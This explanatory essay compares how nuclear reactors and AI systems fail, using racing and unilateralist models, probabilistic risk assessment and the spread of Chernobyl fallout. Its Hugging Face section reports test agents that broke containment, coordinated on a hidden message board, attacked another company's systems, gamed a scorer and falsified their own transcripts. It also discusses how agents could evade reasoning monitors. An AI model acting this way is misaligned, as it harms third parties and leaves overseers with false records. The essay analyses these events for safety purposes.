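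Common methods are harder to trace than a common contractor. Frontier developers train their models on much of the same public text, read the same research and use similar techniques to teach models which requests to refuse, so a trick that gets around one model's safeguards may work on several others. Developers can also rely on the same independent evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, among the evaluators OpenAI has chosen, and Anthropic has also been discussing a review with METR. If METR's methods missed some kind of failure, both companies could be wrongly reassured. INPO's inspections of American reactors have the same drawback.

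### Why more developers might each take more risk

So far we have assumed that p stays the same however many developers there are. But a company with more rivals has more reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

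Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

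Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If e is 0.5, two teams take no risks, but five teams have a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

More surprisingly, the risk can increase when every team knows how capable the others are, because a leader with a rival close behind has to sacrifice safety to stay ahead. With µ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

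Extra teams can also make the race safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, but a weak team is unlikely to win a large race. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, that everyone knows how much risk they are taking and that no regulator intervenes. Real AI companies can make a lot of money by coming second, which should make them less desperate to win than the teams in the model. But they do compete on speed, and Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish its tests, which usually involve thousands of simulations. It doesn't blame the breaches on this deadline, but the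 lack of time may have made the mistake harder to notice.

If competition does raise p, the earlier figures for large groups are too low. Going from 5 developers to 20 raises the chance of an accident from 4.9 to 18.2 per cent if p stays at 1 per cent, but to 33 per cent if p doubles to 2 per cent.

### When nobody is reckless

More developers can increase the danger even if all of them mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas imagine N people who want what is best for everyone. Each of them could take some step alone, such as publishing dangerous research, and does so if they judge that it would do more good than harm. Their judgements contain independent random errors and are as likely to be too low as too high. If the step is harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value by enough to think it worthwhile.

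The chance that at least one person goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance that any one person wrongly decides to do so. In the paper's example, the true value of the step is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This makes p about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody goes ahead is then about 50 per cent with four people and about 97 per cent with 20.

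A single company can decide alone to publish a powerful model's weights, and it cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded. If 19 companies decide that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to publish, the twentieth may still publish one.

People can correct for the problem if they know about it. Someone who is ready to go ahead when everyone else has declined should suspect that they are mistaken. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another LessWrong post, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility act much more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues similarly calculated that, if typical steps are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should go ahead with a step only when their estimate of its value is above about 1, instead of above zero. They also suggest that people follow laws or a group decision when they cannot agree. A company that expects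 to profit from publishing a model may find it hard to doubt its own judgement.

A more basic objection is that acting alone often turns out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the researchers who described the curse concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Their model also implies that a useful step is more likely to happen when many people are free to take it. The danger is greatest for steps that nobody can reverse, so the curse is a stronger argument against publishing a model's weights than against, say, releasing an online chatbot that its developer can switch off.

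### What variety is good for

Having several developers lets them learn from each other's accidents. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and within days it had found its three breaches and told Irregular. Irregular then notified OpenAI on 29 July of another breach involving OpenAI's models. With only one developer, no rival's disclosure would have prompted the search, and the internet connection might have stayed open longer.

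Different models can also respond differently to the same fault. One of Anthropic's older models kept attacking after it had recognised its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Google said Gemini stopped by itself in all three of its cases, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. These are too few cases to rank the developers, but they suggest that a shared fault won't necessarily do the same damage in every model.

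Variety also limits how many people rely on any one model. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance per year of a fault that harms all of its customers. If one company serves everybody, a fault harms everybody about once a century. If 20 companies each serve a twentieth of the customers, a fault will occur about every five years, but it will usually affect only 5 per cent of customers. The average harm per customer is the same, but most societies would find the smaller accidents easier to survive and learn from.

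This doesn't help with accidents whose harm depends little on how many customers a developer has, so each additional developer adds to the risk of such accidents. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, for example, it would make little difference whether its developer had a million users or a thousand.

Developers face the same choice when they pick testers. Suppose any tester has a 1 per cent chance of leaving an internet connection open. If four developers use the same tester, there is a 1 per cent chance that all four are exposed at once. If they use four different testers, the chance that at least one developer is exposed rises to 3.9 per cent, but almost always only one would be. Anthropic says it hires outside testers partly because they offer more varied tests than it could build alone. It would lose some of that benefit if every developer hired the same ones.

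One advantage of a shared supplier is that it can fix a problem for everyone at once. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. The RBMK's designers had the same advantage after 1986.

### What data would settle the question

Nuclear engineers can test many of these ideas because they have records of each reactor. The World Nuclear Association publishes a database, drawn mainly from IAEA records, of each reactor's design, history and performance. AI has no equivalent, and to test the same ideas researchers would need at least a list of developers and major users, and reports of accidents and near misses that identify their causes.

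They would also need to know how much AI work each developer does. Anthropic found breaches in 6 of its 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. We can't work out a developer's risk per year from either figure alone, because it also depends on how many such tests the developer runs. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites 80 incidents that the state says showed a "loss of control", but without comparable figures for other companies, we can't tell whether OpenAI has had more incidents or only recorded more.

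With good records, shared causes would show up as clusters of accidents. If 20 developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of an accident a year, exactly four would have one in the same year about once in 24,000 years. If that happened within the first few years of record-keeping, either the accidents had a common cause or the true risk was far above 1 per cent. To tell which, investigators would need to know which contractors, training data and underlying models the developers shared.

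Finding out whether competition makes developers less careful would be harder. Researchers could compare how long each company tested its models before release with how close its rivals were to releasing theirs. If companies regularly cut testing short when a competitor was about to release a model, and the models they had tested less had more accidents, that would be good evidence that p rises with N.

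## How reactors and AI systems fail, and whether the odds can be calculated

In the early 1970s, American nuclear regulators wanted to know how often to expect a serious accident, but they had too few accidents to count. AI developers have much the same problem now. Nuclear engineers addressed it by breaking an accident down into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure, then combining their probabilities, a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

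### Putting a number on an accident

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses its outside electricity once every ten years. Its diesel generators fail to start one time in 100. If they fail, nine times out of ten the staff restore power before the core overheats. If the core does overheat, the containment building keeps the radioactivity in nine times out of ten. Multiplying the figures along each branch gives the yearly chance of each outcome.

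| What happens after the power cut | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.1 × 0.99 | 9.9% |
| Generators fail, staff restore power in time | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.09% |
| Core overheats, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.009% |
| Core overheats, containment fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001% |

The last two rows add up to 0.01 per cent, or one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) Engineers can also use the tree to decide what to improve. More reliable generators would make core damage rarer, while a stronger containment building would make only releases rarer.

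The figure for the generators comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its causes and joins them with logical ANDs and ORs (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). For an AND, such as a plant that loses power only when both its generators fail, engineers multiply the two probabilities, so generators that each fail one time in ten fail together one time in 100. For an OR, such as a generator that stops if its battery is flat or its fuel line is blocked, they add the two probabilities, which is close enough when both are small.

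The first large test of these methods was the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, which the NRC published in 1975. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf trace the study's ideas to a framework for weighing technological risks that the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in 1969. WASH-1400 estimated the chances of core damage, radioactivity escaping from the containment building, and illness and death among the people exposed. Regulators had previously concentrated on "design-basis" accidents, which a plant must be able to withstand without harming anyone. The study led them to consider rarer sequences of events as well.

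WASH-1400 put core damage at about one case per 20,000 reactor-years. The accident at Three Mile Island happened after about 500 reactor-years of American operation. If the estimate was right, the chance of an accident that early was about 2.5 per cent. That isn't low enough to prove the study wrong, but there were good reasons to doubt it. It had analysed only two plants in detail, and neither shared Three Mile Island's design. Guerra and Khlaaf add that its data on equipment reliability were uncertain and that it overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979.

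One of the two plants that WASH-1400 covered was Peach Bottom, which the NRC later ordered to shut down because operators were sleeping on the job. The report allowed for human error, but it is hard to see how anyone in 1975 could have estimated the probability of that.

The study ranked dangers better than it measured them. It found that small leaks of cooling water contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident began with a small leak through a stuck valve. An assessment can therefore be useful even if its estimate of the overall risk is wrong.

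The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, but the accident rate depends on what we count. There were three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. They destroyed five reactor cores, three of them at Fukushima, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Fuel also melted or broke up in lesser accidents at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, at Leningrad in 1975, and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding those four to the five destroyed cores brings the rate to about one per 2,200. A government planning evacuations should probably count accidents, while an insurer that has to pay for wrecked reactors should count reactors.

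All of these rates are higher than WASH-1400's, though the comparison is rough because the study covered American reactors, not RBMKs. Even if the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least three accidents by now would be about 8 per cent. After seventy years of nuclear power, we still can't determine the rate of its worst accidents precisely from the record alone.

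### Barriers that fail together

Defence in depth can make the probability of an accident very small. If a plant has three barriers that fail independently, each once in 100 demands, all three fail together once in a million demands (100 × 100 × 100). Engineers could not measure a rate that low directly, but they can easily measure a rate of one in 100.

The calculation works only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one cause that defeats all three. Each barrier still fails once in 100 demands, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. But the shared cause occurs once in 1,000 demands, so all three barriers fail together about a thousand times as often as calculated. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would defeat it too.

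This is roughly what happened to the generators at Fukushima. The site had 13 for its six reactors, probably enough if the main danger had been a generator failing to start, but most of them, or the electrical equipment they needed, were low enough for the same wave to reach. The only one that kept working survived because it was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. A plant with two or three generators of different kinds in different places might have done better than one with a dozen in the basement.

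Engineers can add shared causes to a fault tree once they have thought of them. Tokyo Electric Power had already calculated in 2008 that a much higher tsunami was possible, so its absence from the fault tree was partly a failure of management. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the accident, a problem that better mathematics would not have corrected.

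### How AI systems go wrong

Some AI failures are ordinary errors, like those of the hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The odds of these failures are the easiest to calculate. A hospital can run the tool on a few thousand past patients and count its mistakes, and the error rate will hold as long as future patients resemble past ones.

The odds of misuse are harder to calculate, because the model may work perfectly while a criminal uses it to write malicious software. The risk depends on how many people want to do this, how skilled they are and what they try next when an attempt fails. The odds of sabotage at a nuclear plant are hard to calculate for a similar reason, since saboteurs, unlike earthquakes, choose the weakest point.

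A third kind of failure comes from a badly specified goal. Developers train a model by rewarding it for results they can measure, and the measure never quite matches what they want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites an old example of an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent could earn points by hitting targets along the course, so it circled the same targets endlessly and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. A more capable system can find shortcuts its developers haven't imagined, so this kind of failure may get worse as models improve.

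Deception, in which a system gives people a false picture of what it is doing, also undermines the other estimates. Engineers can learn how reliable a generator is by starting it regularly, because a generator can't detect a test and change how it runs. If an AI system can tell when it is being tested and acts differently, its test results may be poor evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

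The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, involved both reward hacking and deception. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

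The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that "thousands" of agents collaborated on the board, more than METR counted.

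METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They weren't trying to harm Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use could not be exploited. They soon worked out how to produce the right flag by cheating, but they had read about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that many kept going because of what they believed about the scorer.

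The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never made the second check, so the operation did nothing for their scores. This should worry anyone who hopes to predict such accidents from a system's goals, because an engineer who knew exactly how the scorer worked would have seen no reason for the agents to attack another company.

OpenAI had evidence that impossible tasks were a problem. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. It found that agents rarely gave up, and that some took bigger risks the longer they worked. Agents also adopted goals from each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, while others refused to take part.

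The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but an engineer reading the same transcripts would also have been misled.

METR's findings have some limits. Its two investigators and a third from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its wording. The broad picture is still convincing, because OpenAI published much the same account of its own failure.

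### Which barriers failed

OpenAI had several barriers that should have prevented the break-in or stopped it early. Two of them, keeping the agents apart and keeping them off the internet, depended on the same internal service, which the agents used to install software. By exploiting that service, the agents could get around both barriers. This was a common-cause failure like Fukushima's, though it did much less harm.

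OpenAI had also left out of the test the instructions and surrounding software that make bad behaviour less likely in the public version of ChatGPT. It later found that adding them could make a model's attempts to compromise the infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundred times rarer. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not connected them to this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this sort of behaviour after studying the incident, so the comparison probably makes them look better than they are.

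OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised internet access and an agent using a message board. In early July, so much agent activity went through the shared service that it broke down. Engineers fixed one of the weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of the repair didn't know what the other team had seen. The agents had a new board by 8 July, but OpenAI didn't uncover the activity until 19 July, eight days after the attack began.

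This resembles the stuck valve in Ohio in 1977, because the crew at Three Mile Island was never told what had been learned from it. It supports the view that AI companies can repeat the nuclear industry's mistakes even though their products are very different.

### When the system can search for gaps

Better management would have helped, but an AI agent would still differ from a reactor in a basic way. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an AI system can itself discover and exploit ways to fail that nobody knew about. Steam in a reactor may burst a weak pipe, but it doesn't test the pipes and learn which is weakest.

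Suppose again that there are three barriers, and that an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each one on a single attempt. If it has to get past all three in one go, it needs a million attempts on average. But if it can keep its place after each success, it needs only about 300, because the 100 or so attempts for each barrier are added together instead of multiplied. If agents share what they learn, only one of them has to find the gap in each barrier.

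Monitoring can restore much of the protection. Suppose each attempt also has a 5 in 100 chance of alerting someone who then stops every agent for good. At each barrier, the agents are five times as likely to be caught as to succeed, so their chance of getting past it before anyone stops them is 1 in 6. Their chance of getting past all three is 1 in 216. Launching more agents brings a breach or an alert sooner but doesn't improve the agents' odds, because one alert stops them all.

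By this reasoning, monitoring AI agents for attempts to get past the barriers, and stopping all activity when an attempt is detected, gives more protection than adding another barrier. OpenAI's July test had no such monitoring, and there was no complete stop after the repairs. The company now requires monitoring for tests and training in which its stronger models use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

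But the monitor has to be independent of the agents. If they can falsify the record it reads, or learn to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning, the barriers and the monitor may fail together. The 5 in 100 would then fall without anybody noticing. Researchers quoted by Axios say that better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat. Making each barrier ten times stronger, for example, would only raise the number of attempts the agents need from 300 to 3,000. It would help more if developers trained the agents not to try.

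### Growth that feeds itself

People also compare AI with a chain reaction because AI can help to build better AI. The speed at which a chain reaction grows depends on how much each generation of neutrons adds and how long it lasts. If every generation is 0.1 per cent larger than the last and lasts 0.1 seconds, there are ten generations in a second, and the reaction grows by a factor of 1.001^10, or about 1 per cent a second, which operators can manage. If each generation lasts a millisecond, there are 1,000 in a second, and the reaction grows by a factor of 1.001^1000, or about 2.7, every second. The late neutrons described earlier keep the average generation long, but at Chernobyl the reaction could grow without them.

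*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI research has a similar threshold. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models speed up research, and faster research produces better algorithms. The paper measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1 per cent. It multiplies the elasticities to get the strength of the loop, then adds the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. That effect is weak in most industries, where each new discovery tends to take more work than the last.

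If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when a company adds no researchers or computing power. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration. If, for example, past discoveries contribute 0.3 and the loop through AI contributes 0.5, the total is 0.8, and progress would gradually slow unless the company kept adding people and chips.

A finding that AI is below the paper's threshold is much less reassuring than the same finding about a reactor. A reactor's chain reaction dies down below its threshold, but AI can still improve quickly there because companies keep adding people and chips. The two also differ above the threshold, where a reactor's chain reaction grows at a steady percentage rate, while AI's percentage rate of growth would itself keep rising.

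Cunningham and colleagues estimate that feedback in AI research would become self-sustaining if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made the research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, so the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but it seems to be getting stronger.

The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, which would be enough to put AI over the threshold. It relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic has reported about 4 times. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

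The growth might stop if research runs short of computing power for experiments, good data, or people to decide what is worth trying. A well-designed water-cooled reactor has a similar limit, because the reaction weakens when the water boils away. But a company has a strong incentive to remove its own limits by buying more chips, and better models bring in money to pay for them. The RBMK's operators likewise made their reactor less stable by removing its fixed absorbers to save fuel.

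AI research at least moves slowly enough for people to respond, since training a new generation of models takes months. The message board grew much faster, with more than 50 agents joining within a few hours of the first post. Each new post gave other agents something to find. The number of agents OpenAI had launched limited this growth, and some of the later increase came from new batches it started on 10 and 11 July. But the board still grew too fast for OpenAI, which took days to notice it.

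The use of AI in AI research matters for estimating accident odds even if the feedback never becomes self-sustaining. An estimate for a reactor may stay useful for decades, but one for an AI model may be out of date when the next model arrives. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that can fully build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

### Adapting the nuclear methods

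Wisakanto and colleagues have tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to these difficulties. Their assessors go through a system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, and ask how each might lead to harm, rather than starting from a list of well-known dangers. They trace possible paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For each path, they choose broad bands, such as a factor of ten, for likelihood and severity, and write down their assumptions.

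When nobody has data, giving a band is more honest than giving an exact figure, and critics can check the assumptions if they are written down. But a band is still a judgement. Two careful assessors could put the same risk in bands a hundred times apart, and we couldn't use the method to determine which of them was right.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the remaining obstacles to estimating AI risk. They compare two approaches. In one, researchers break a particular kind of attack into steps, estimate how often it succeeds without AI, and ask experts how much AI would improve the attacker's chances at each step. In the other, researchers draw a network of causes and update the probabilities as new evidence comes in. Jackson and colleagues include people who developed these approaches and so have an interest in the field's success, but they are frank about its problems.

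Critics of WASH-1400 would have recognized several of those problems. Most AI risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links is laborious because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten. The risk models also cover only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, so their totals are better read as minimum estimates, while a regulator needs a maximum to judge whether a system is safe.

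The biggest difficulty is checking the results, because the AI catastrophes that these risk models describe haven't happened. Some researchers save time by using language models in place of experts, which adds the problem of relying on AI to judge how dangerous AI is. The workshop's suggestion to build several different risk models and compare them seems sensible. If the models give different estimates of a risk but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, a company can still act on the result, as the nuclear industry could have acted on WASH-1400's warning about small leaks.

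Other researchers want to borrow the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kierans and colleagues think better catalogues of AI risks are making it easier to bring safety cases over from nuclear power. A safety case doesn't need to produce a probability, which makes it more practical for AI. One could have been useful before the July test, because arguing that the agents could not reach the internet would have required somebody to list everything the claim depended on, including the shared service. But Jackson and colleagues caution that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk and that their claims can be hard to verify.

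Heidy Khlaaf and Guerra object to plans by AI and nuclear companies to have language models draft the licensing documents for reactors. They argue that licensing exists so that engineers reason about a plant, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. A program that produces the document faster does none of this for them, and a small error could have serious consequences. Their objection is to the use of AI in nuclear licensing, but it seems to apply even more strongly to AI developers. If a company had a model write the safety case for the next model, it might end up with a persuasive document whose argument none of its engineers understood.

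### What would make the odds calculable

AI developers would first need a unit for measuring how much their systems operate. Reactor-years work because one reactor's year is roughly comparable with another's. The number of runs would be a poor unit for AI agents, since a run may last a minute or a week. Hours of work or computing power would probably be better, since agents that OpenAI allowed to do a great deal of reasoning were mainly responsible for the July incident. A useful figure might be the number of attempts to leave a test environment per million agent-hours, for a specific model and set of safeguards.

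Calculating the odds from tests would also take many trials. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs found breaches in six. Even if it had found none, it could only have ruled out a rate above about 1 in 47,000, which is not very low for an industry that starts tens of thousands of agents in a single test. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, and the company would have to restart the count whenever it changed the model substantially.

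Near misses would provide evidence sooner. If companies reported every case in which an agent got past one barrier but not the next, analysts could estimate how often each barrier fails and, more importantly, how often two fail together. OpenAI's later experiment, which measured how much its usual safeguards would have helped, is a good start. Testers should also remove several barriers at once, since testing them one at a time would miss a shared weakness.

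When an AI system searches for a way out of a test environment, how hard it searches matters as much as how many times it tries. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes a skilled person with good tools needs to open one. Developers could rate a test environment similarly by how much computing power their best model must use to get out. That figure would fall as models improved, and a company could use it to decide when to replace its barriers.

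Such measurements could cover the first two of WASH-1400's three levels, but not the third. A developer could measure how often agents escape from a test environment, which corresponds roughly to core damage. If companies reported incidents honestly, the industry could estimate how often an escaped agent reaches somebody else's systems, as one did at Hugging Face. The chance that such an agent then kills people, or that nobody can stop it, would still be a matter of judgement. A careful assessment would give that chance as a wide range and keep it separate from the other two figures, because multiplying them together would produce a result at least as uncertain as the last step.

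## How far a single failure spreads

The total harm from accidents depends on how far each one spreads as well as how often they happen. Wind spread the fallout from Chernobyl. The defect behind the accident had spread years earlier, when Soviet engineers built more than a dozen reactors with the same control rods. With AI, the dangerous capability can spread too, because anyone who copies a model's weights has a model that can do everything the original could. Chernobyl's fallout made Swedish farmers keep their cows indoors, but it didn't give anyone in Sweden the means to cause another such accident.

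A remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, switching off a faulty model stops it from doing more harm but doesn't recover stolen data or delete copies people have already downloaded.

### From the plume to the pasture

The burning reactor released radioactive material for about ten days. According to UNSCEAR's *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), the wind carried it west and north at first and later in every direction, and scientists could measure traces of it in almost every country in the northern hemisphere.

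The radioactive cloud from Chernobyl reached the Nordic countries late on 27 April, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Contamination and Radiation Exposure, Evaluation and Measures in the Nordic Countries* (1996). The next morning, workers arriving at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km from the accident, set off its radiation alarms. The radioactivity seemed to come from their shoes. The Geological Survey of Sweden's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident* reports that people first suspected a leak at Forsmark itself, and that the plant sent away everyone not needed for safe operation.

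Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout* how the Swedes found the real source. They soon found high radiation along the whole east coast. Defence researchers established that it came from a reactor, not a bomb. The Swedish weather service, which sent them daily calculations of the air's path, traced the air back towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Suspicion fell first on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which was much closer than Chernobyl.

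Rain largely determined where the fallout landed. The highest readings in Sweden were near the city of Gävle, where it rained as the cloud passed over. A ploughed field in one rainy district received about a hundred times as much caesium-137 as a lawn in Stockholm.

How long the fallout stayed dangerous depended on its half-life, the time it takes for half of a radioactive substance to decay. Iodine-131, with a half-life of 8 days, and caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, mattered most to the public. After 80 days, or ten half-lives of iodine-131, about a thousandth of the iodine was left, but 99.5 per cent of the caesium remained. Today, 40 years after the accident, about 40 per cent of the caesium remains. Measured by radioactivity, the reactor released about 20 times as much iodine as caesium, but within about five weeks there was less iodine left than caesium.

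How far the harm from radioactive iodine spread depended partly on what governments did in the first weeks, even after the cloud had reached them. Cows ate the iodine with the grass, children drank it in their milk, and it collected in their thyroid glands. Keeping fresh milk off the market for a few weeks would prevent much of this, and many European countries did so. Poland quickly handed out iodine tablets, which stop the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. The Soviet authorities gave farmers no timely advice, but they did distribute tablets in Pripyat, the town next to the plant. According to the Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl's Legacy*, a review by United Nations agencies and the three worst-affected countries, the tablets cut the average thyroid dose there to a sixth. Doctors in the affected regions registered roughly 20,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who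 were under 18 in 1986. UNSCEAR attributes about a quarter of these to radiation, according to UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site* (2018).

Caesium has lasted much longer. Soviet officials classed land as contaminated if each square metre held more than 37 kilobecquerels of it, or enough for 37,000 atoms to decay every second. About 150,000 square kilometres of the Soviet Union and 45,000 square kilometres elsewhere in Europe exceeded that limit. UNSCEAR cites a forecast that the contaminated share of Belarus will fall from 23 per cent in 1986 to 10 per cent in 2046. Three-quarters of the caesium will have decayed by then, but much of the land started far above the limit. The worst land on UNSCEAR's map, at 3,700 kilobecquerels per square metre, would take about 200 years to drop below the limit by decay alone.

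Most people, though, received little radiation from the fallout. The six million who stayed in the contaminated areas received an average extra dose of about 9 millisieverts over 20 years, roughly as much as from one CT scan.

The exclusion zone around the plant was still in force on the fortieth anniversary of the accident (RTÉ, 2026). Energy Daily puts the uninhabitable area at about 4,800 square kilometres and says, citing the IAEA, that people cannot safely live there for 24,000 years. The 24,000-year figure is misleading because it is the half-life of plutonium-239, not the time until the land becomes safe. UNSCEAR expects only traces of plutonium to remain in the very long term. The Chernobyl Forum thought some land-use restrictions would have to last for decades.

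### One design, fourteen reactors

Unlike the fallout, which the wind carried, Chernobyl's design defect was already present at other plants before the accident. World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* lists 14 RBMKs that had started up before 1986, at Chernobyl and four other sites. When Unit 4 exploded, the other 13 had the same positive void coefficient and the same kind of control rods.

Engineers could at least find every one of them. Their repairs dealt with each part of the accident:

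- They put 80 to 90 extra fixed absorbers into each core and used more highly enriched fuel to compensate. This cut the effect of losing the cooling water from about 5β to about 1β.
- They raised the margin of control rods that had to stay in the core, from between 26 and 30 in normal running to between 43 and 48, and put a display of the figure in the control room.
- They redesigned the rods so that no water was left below the graphite for it to push out, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12.
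- They added a fast shutdown system of 24 rods that reduces reactivity by at least 2β in under 2.5 seconds. That is more than the loss of all the cooling water would now add.

New operating rules also set a minimum power of 700 megawatts, the limit that Soviet officials had wrongly accused the crew of breaking in 1986.

These changes took years. Engineers tested the fast shutdown system at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988, and the plants were still switching to the new fuel when the IAEA published INSAG-7 in 1992. INSAG warned that the new fuel would help only if operators didn't keep each load in the reactor longer, since that would push the void coefficient back up. The economic pressure that had helped make the original design dangerous could therefore have undone part of the repair.

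Meanwhile the other RBMK reactors kept running. Chernobyl's Unit 2 closed in 1991, Unit 1 in 1996 and Unit 3, the last, in 2000. Soviet engineers started up another RBMK, Smolensk 3, in 1990, and Russia plans to run it until 2050. No RBMK has since had an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, so the repairs seem to have worked. But for a time after April 1986, millions of people lived near reactors with a defect that everybody in the industry knew about.

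### One model, many users

Most people use a frontier model over the internet, while the model itself runs on computers that its developer controls. One model may serve millions of people this way. A defect in the model reaches all of them on the same day, whereas a fault in a reactor design takes years to reach a utility because the reactor has to be built first. But the developer can also correct the model for everyone at once.

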